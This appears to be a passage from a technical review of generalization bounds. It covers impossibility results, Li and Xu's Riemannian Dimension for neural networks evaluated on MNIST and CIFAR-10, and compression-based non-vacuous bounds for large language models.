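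A bound that depends on the sample can distinguish the cases, because 386 of the 1,386 examples in the first sample repeat an earlier input and none do in the second. Zhou and colleagues' bound for interpolators uses this difference. It does not apply to the first sample, where conflicting labels on repeated inputs make zero training error impossible.

The two negative results also differ in whether the bound may depend on the data distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter's result applies even to bounds designed for one known distribution, but only if they are two-sided. Bartlett and Long's theorem covers one-sided bounds, but only if a single formula is valid for a broad set of distributions, so it does not exclude a bound whose prior depends on the distribution.

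### Bounds that read both the model and the sample

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) studies when a generalization bound can be tight, meaning close to the true risk under every distribution. The bounds it considers may use the hypothesis, the whole sample, and even knowledge of the algorithm. If an algorithm learns certain problems well enough from samples that are small relative to the class, no bound for that algorithm is tight.

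Parity functions illustrate the difficulty. Suppose each input is a random string of 1,001 bits, and its label is whether the number of ones in a fixed but unknown set of positions is odd. At least two parity functions always fit a sample of 1,000 examples perfectly. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns one of the functions that fit has a risk of either 0 or 1/2.

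If the true parity function was chosen at random, all those that fit the sample are equally likely to be true, so the learner is wrong at least half the time. A bound with 95% confidence must therefore be at least 1/2 on at least 90% of samples, even when the learner has found the right function. A learner that ignores the data and always predicts "even" does worse, but its risk is exactly 1/2 for every nonempty set of positions, so a bound of 1/2 is tight. With 20 more examples than there are bits, the chance that more than one parity function fits is below one in a million, and the difficulty disappears.

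The theorem requires tightness under every distribution, so it does not rule out valid bounds that are tight only for some hypotheses, such as those obtained from a prior. Suppose a user expects the label to depend on at most three positions, and spreads half of the prior mass evenly over the 167 million parity functions of that kind and the other half evenly over the rest. For a hypothesis with no training errors, the Occam argument bounds the risk by (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.023 for a parity function of at most three positions. Its risk can only be 0 or 1/2, so at that confidence level the function is exactly right. For all other parity functions the bound is 0.70, which is uninformative because their risk is never above 1/2.

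## Hypothesis-dependent bounds computed for neural networks

The pointwise dimension of a trained network is small only if the prior puts enough mass on networks with similar losses, and a prior spread evenly over millions of weights may put almost none there. Li and Xu construct a better prior for fully connected networks. Their complexity measure decreases as networks grow, but the resulting bounds are still vacuous. Bounds for language models instead use priors that put weight on individual encoded models, and some of these bounds are informative.

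### Which changes to the weights matter

Suppose a network has L layers of widths d₁, …, d_L and inputs of dimension d₀. Layer l multiplies the previous layer's outputs, called features, by a weight matrix W_l and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Let F_{l−1} be the matrix of features that enter layer l, with one column for each of the n training inputs.

Changing W_l by Δ_l affects the layer's output on the training inputs only through the product Δ_l·F_{l−1}. If the features of all training inputs lie close to a 12-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, most changes to the weights barely affect the network's predictions for those inputs.

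With several layers, all the weights can change at once. Li and Xu separate the changes with an exact identity, which for two matrices is

W₂′W₁′ − W₂W₁ = W₂′(W₁′ − W₁) + (W₂′ − W₂)W₁.

Each term on the right involves a change in only one layer. The identity is exact, so it also holds for large changes. Applied to the whole network, it bounds the squared change in the outputs by the sum over layers of L·M_l²·‖Δ_l·F_{l−1}‖², where M_l bounds how much the later layers can amplify a change in the output of layer l.

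The eigenvalues of A_l = L·M_l²·F_{l−1}F_{l−1}ᵀ measure how far the features extend in each direction, scaled by this amplification. Let R be a limit on the size of the weights and ε the change in output that we are willing to ignore. The effective rank r is the number of eigenvalues λₖ for which λₖR² is at least nε²/2, and the effective dimension is

d_eff = ½ · Σ ln( 8R²λₖ/(nε²) ),

where the sum runs over those r eigenvalues.

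For example, in units where R² = nε², the threshold for λₖ is 1/2. If the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the effective rank is 3 and the effective dimension is half of ln 800 + ln 80 + ln 8, or 6.6. A thousand more eigenvalues of 0.01 would add nothing, but a thousand eigenvalues of 1 would give an effective dimension of 1,040.

The logarithm also reduces the effect of the amplification factors. Ten layers that each triple a signal amplify it 59,049 times. Bounds based on products of weight norms include this full factor, whereas here its logarithm adds about 11 for each direction already above the threshold. The amplification can also raise more directions above the threshold, but this has little effect if the eigenvalues fall quickly.

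### Choosing a rank, a subspace and the weights

If a user knew the important directions in advance, a uniform prior over weights in that subspace would do. Each of the d_l neurons in layer l has its own row of weights, so the cost would be about d_l·d_eff. But the directions depend on the trained weights, and a prior chosen to match them would depend on the sample. Li and Xu therefore let the prior draw the subspace at random. For each layer, it draws

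1. a rank r between 1 and d_{l−1},
2. a subspace of dimension r, uniformly from all subspaces of that dimension,
3. weights, uniformly from a ball in that subspace.

The mass near the trained network is at least the probability that every draw lands close enough, so the negative log probabilities of the draws add up. The rank contributes only ln d_{l−1}. The subspace's contribution is easiest to see for a line in a plane. A random line through the origin falls within one degree of a given line with probability 1/90, which contributes ln 90, or about 4.5. Matching the line to within a tenth of a degree contributes 6.8. A line in d dimensions has d − 1 angles to match, so the contribution grows roughly in proportion to d. The match can be loose in directions where the features are small, because an error there hardly changes the output, so the subspace contributes about d_{l−1}·d_eff.

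A further ln n pays for not knowing the overall size of the weights. The total, which Li and Xu call the Riemannian Dimension, is

d_R = Σ [ (d_l + d_{l−1})·d_eff(A_l) + ln d_{l−1} + ln n ],

summed over the layers. Up to constants inside the logarithms, it is an upper bound on the pointwise dimension of the trained network when we measure distance on the training inputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. If its incoming features have an effective dimension of 36, it adds about 295,000 to the total.

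### Features on the training sample and on new data

The generalization bound must also account for distances between networks on new data, so Li and Xu's unconditional theorem adds n times the expected feature products on new inputs to F_{l−1}F_{l−1}ᵀ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all networks whose weights lie in a given ball. It requires a bounded loss that changes at a bounded rate with the network's output, and amplification limits that remain valid for nearby weights and new inputs. The bound can't be computed from the sample because the expected feature products depend on the unknown data distribution.

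A second theorem uses only the training features, but it needs an extra condition. In directions where the mean squared feature on the sample is above the threshold, its value on new data must be at most a constant times its value on the sample. In all other directions, its value on new data must be at most a constant times the threshold. The condition has to hold at every layer and precision, for every network in the ball, so checking one trained network on fresh data would not be enough.

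The condition can fail, for example, if a network maps all its training inputs to a single line but spreads new inputs over hundreds of directions. The training features then have an effective rank of 1, but the network's behavior on new inputs depends on many weights that are missing from the computable formula. Li and Xu leave open whether mild assumptions on the feature distribution exclude such cases, even for two-layer networks. They suggest sample splitting as another possible approach.

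### Complexity measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Li and Xu evaluated the computable formula on two families of networks. The first family is fully connected networks with nine hidden layers, trained on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always have 2,048 neurons each, and the other seven all have the same width, which varies from 64 to 4,096 between networks. The second family is ResNets, image networks with convolutions and shortcut connections, trained on CIFAR-10 at depths from 20 to 110 layers. Every network fits its training data almost perfectly. In the table, the gap is test error minus training error, and the last column is the square root of the complexity divided by n, with n = 60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

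| Network | Parameters (millions) | Measured gap | Complexity d_R (millions) | √(d_R/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 | 2.05% | 64.3 | 32.7 |
| MNIST, width 128 | 6.2 | 1.87% | 61.0 | 31.9 |
| MNIST, width 256 | 6.7 | 1.91% | 55.9 | 30.5 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 8.4 | 1.86% | 53.2 | 29.8 |
| MNIST, width 1,024 | 14.2 | 2.15% | 52.7 | 29.6 |
| MNIST, width 2,048 | 35.2 | 1.60% | 49.7 | 28.8 |
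| MNIST, width 4,096 | 114.9 | 2.10% | 48.0 | 28.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 7.52% | 8.8 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 0.46 | 6.95% | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | 0.66 | 6.27% | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.85 | 6.37% | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-74 | 1.14 | 6.15% | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.72 | 5.76% | 2.6 | 7.2 |

No gap in error rate can exceed 1, so all of these bounds are vacuous, even before adding ε and multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. Bringing the last entry for the widest MNIST network down to 0.5 at the same complexity would take about 190 million training images. For that network, the sum of the widths d_l + d_{l−1} over all layers is 66,330, so the complexity would exceed the number of training examples, 60,000, even if every layer had an effective dimension of 1.

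The trend is more encouraging. The Riemannian Dimension falls by a quarter between the narrowest and widest MNIST networks, while the number of parameters grows 19-fold. Over the same range, an estimate of the VC dimension grows from 0.9 billion to 21 billion, and a bound based on spectral norms, which measure how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector, rises from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 15 × 10¹⁵. The Riemannian Dimension also falls by orders of magnitude during training, after a short initial phase, which Li and Xu take as evidence that stochastic gradient descent favors networks of low complexity.

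It is less clear whether the complexity predicts the measured gap. On MNIST, the gap does not fall steadily with width, and the network with the lower complexity has the smaller gap in 11 of the 21 pairs, about what chance would give. This is a weak test, because the gaps range only from 1.60% to 2.15% and each has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the complexity orders 13 of 15 pairs correctly, but predicting a smaller gap for the deeper network orders 14 correctly. Networks trained on random labels would be a harder test, since their gaps are large and a useful complexity should be much higher for them.

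The reduction in the bound comes from the later layers. In the widest MNIST network, the effective rank is 704 for the inputs, 2,048 for the first hidden layer and 1,009 for the second. For the remaining seven layers, each with 4,096 neurons, it is between 12 and 59. In ResNet-110, the effective rank is zero at four of the five depths that Li and Xu list.

An effective rank of zero means only that the features fall below the threshold at the chosen precision ε, not that they have vanished. For each network, Li and Xu search for the ε that minimizes the bound, over a range that extends to where every effective rank is zero. When the complexity term is 7 or more, a coarser precision can lower the total even if ε is above 1, where the bound is already vacuous. The table therefore lists the networks' complexities at different precisions, some of which may be too coarse to be useful.

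The ResNet figures involve further approximations. Li and Xu treat these networks as fully connected, and to save memory they replace each feature matrix with a random sketch that has at most one eighth as many dimensions. All five effective ranks reported for ResNet-20 are exactly one eighth of the layer's dimension, the maximum possible with such a sketch. The true complexity of ResNet-20 may therefore be higher, which would make the decline with depth steeper. For both families, Li and Xu also use the product of the spectral norms in place of the amplification limits M_l, which is valid only if the product is also large enough for the nearby networks in the proof.

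### Short codes for language models

Compression bounds apply the Occam bound with a code fixed in advance, so each bit of a model's codeword adds ln 2 to its penalty. Whether the bound is informative depends on the penalty per training example. The widest MNIST network has a complexity of 800 per image. Language models train on many more tokens (words or pieces of words) than they have parameters. A model with 4 bits and 20 training tokens per parameter has a penalty of only 0.14 per token.

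A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. This loss has no upper limit, so the Occam bound does not apply directly. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) solved this by smoothing the predictions, mixing the model's probabilities with a small share α of the uniform distribution over all V tokens. The smoothed model's loss never exceeds ln(V/α), which is 13.1 nats for about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1. In this literature, a bound counts as vacuous if it is no better than the loss from uniform guessing, which is ln V, or 10.8 nats.

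Neighboring tokens in a text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the examples. This leaves far fewer examples relative to the length of the code. With 8 million documents and a loss that ranges over 13.1 nats, a code of one million bytes would give a bound of 7.7 nats on the generalization gap. A model with 124 million parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would get 61 nats.

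Training the models in a compressed form called SubLoRA makes the codes short enough. It starts from random weights and can change each weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices, whose entries must lie in a random low-dimensional subspace. The code then records only the coordinates in that subspace. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens, this gave the first nonvacuous bounds for language models, including models with more than 800 million parameters. The guarantee covers the average loss on new documents, but the compression damages the models. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the models with nonvacuous document-level bounds write ungrammatical text.

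### Treating each token as an example

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* instead bounds a token-level risk, for which every token counts as an example, and gives nonvacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. This risk is the expected loss when the next token at each position is redrawn from the true distribution given the training text before it, averaged over all positions. For a model fixed in advance, the difference between the expected and actual loss at each position has mean zero given the preceding text. Sums of such differences concentrate around zero even though the tokens depend on one another, and a union bound with the code's weights extends the result to all encoded models.

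This guarantee is narrower than the one for documents. It covers how well the model would predict other continuations of phrases in the training data, such as "the weather tomorrow will be", but does not directly cover phrases that never appear there.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by taking the variation of the loss into account. For a model with N parameters stored at b bits each and trained on D tokens, let C be the penalty per token, which is almost exactly b·ln 2·N/D. The risk of the compressed and smoothed model exceeds the training loss of the original by at most

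C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + (the increase in training loss from rounding the weights),

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The √(2C) term is the price of smoothing.

In a typical case from Finzi and colleagues, with 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the sum is about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the guaranteed risk is 3.8 nats, well below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a geometric-mean probability of 13.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to 2.2%. The guarantee is informative but far from observed performance.

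They computed the bound at 99% confidence for the Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They used checkpoints with about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation, and rounded the weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because the rounding failed. The bound improved with model size, mainly because the training loss fell. The two largest terms in the gap, C·ln V and √(2C), total about 2.0 nats at this precision and do not shrink as the models grow, because the ratio of parameters to tokens stays fixed.

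Finzi and colleagues suspected that larger models hold less information per parameter. They estimated the information in each model from its training curve and found that it grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. If so, C would fall as models grow. However, the estimate does not provide a code that could reproduce the model, so it does not yield a rigorous bound.

### Encoding the training process

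*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) supplies such a code by recording how to train the model instead of recording its weights. A teacher and a student start as identical networks. The teacher trains on real text, and the student trains only on text it generates. At each step, the student uses a known random seed to generate a numbered list of candidate batches. The teacher picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the code records its number. Anyone with the initial network, the training rule, the seed and the list of numbers can rebuild the student without the teacher.

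Each number takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits. When the two networks agree, the first candidate is suitable and the number takes only a few bits, however unpredictable the text is. If the divergence is 20 bits, finding a suitable candidate takes about a million tries. Because the number of tries grows exponentially with the divergence, Qiu and colleagues never carry out the search, and a bound requires only that the code exists. Instead, they draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the student data from the same distribution, and add up the divergences. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimate that the actual code length would differ from this sum by less than 1%, with 99% probability.

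The prior behind this code depends on the architecture, the initial weights, the training rule and the seed, all of which the user can fix before seeing the data. It assigns higher probability to networks that training can reach with few instructions. Li and Xu's prior treats all subspaces of a given dimension alike, so their bound includes a term for locating the right one in every layer.

For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code needs about 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. Reducing the code from 4 bits per parameter to 1 lowers C·ln V from 1.50 to 0.38 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and √(2C) from 0.53 to 0.26. Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to one billion parameters on web text from the FineWeb collection, and smaller ones on images and on OpenWebText split into single characters. At 20 tokens per parameter, their bounds were tighter than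 those from an idealized 4-bit code that loses no accuracy, and they improved with scale.

On OpenWebText, the certified gap was as low as 0.26 nats per character, for a model with 247 million parameters. Uniform guessing among the 96 characters has a loss of 4.56 nats. In a separate comparison with the data fixed at 2 billion characters, the bound on the risk fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. The larger models also had shorter codes at the same loss.

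Unlike a parameter count, the code length depends on the training history. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the complexity terms rose faster, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data. The code can only grow, so it still includes information that the model learned early and later forgot.

These bounds cover different objects, which matters as much as their size.

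| Bound | Models and data | Certified value | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | Over 800 million parameters, OpenWebText | Better than uniform guessing | Loss of a heavily compressed, smoothed model on new documents |
| Finzi and colleagues | Pythia models below 12 billion parameters, the Pile | A gap of about 1.8 nats per token in their worked case | Loss of a rounded, smoothed model on redrawn tokens in the training contexts |
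| Qiu and colleagues | 247 million parameters, OpenWebText | A gap of 0.26 nats per character | Loss of a smoothed student on redrawn characters in the training contexts |

In the last row, the student is a separate network that imitates the teacher, the network that trained on real text. The student's guarantee does not transfer to the teacher. Anyone who wants to certify an existing model this way must first train a student from it and then use the student in its place.

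Finzi and colleagues point out that low loss on redrawn tokens does not yet guarantee good predictions over whole sequences, and that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than either. They also acknowledge that the training curve from the initial training on text gives evidence that a model's complexity is low but does not explain why. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies a later stage of training, in which models receive rewards for answers that can be checked automatically.
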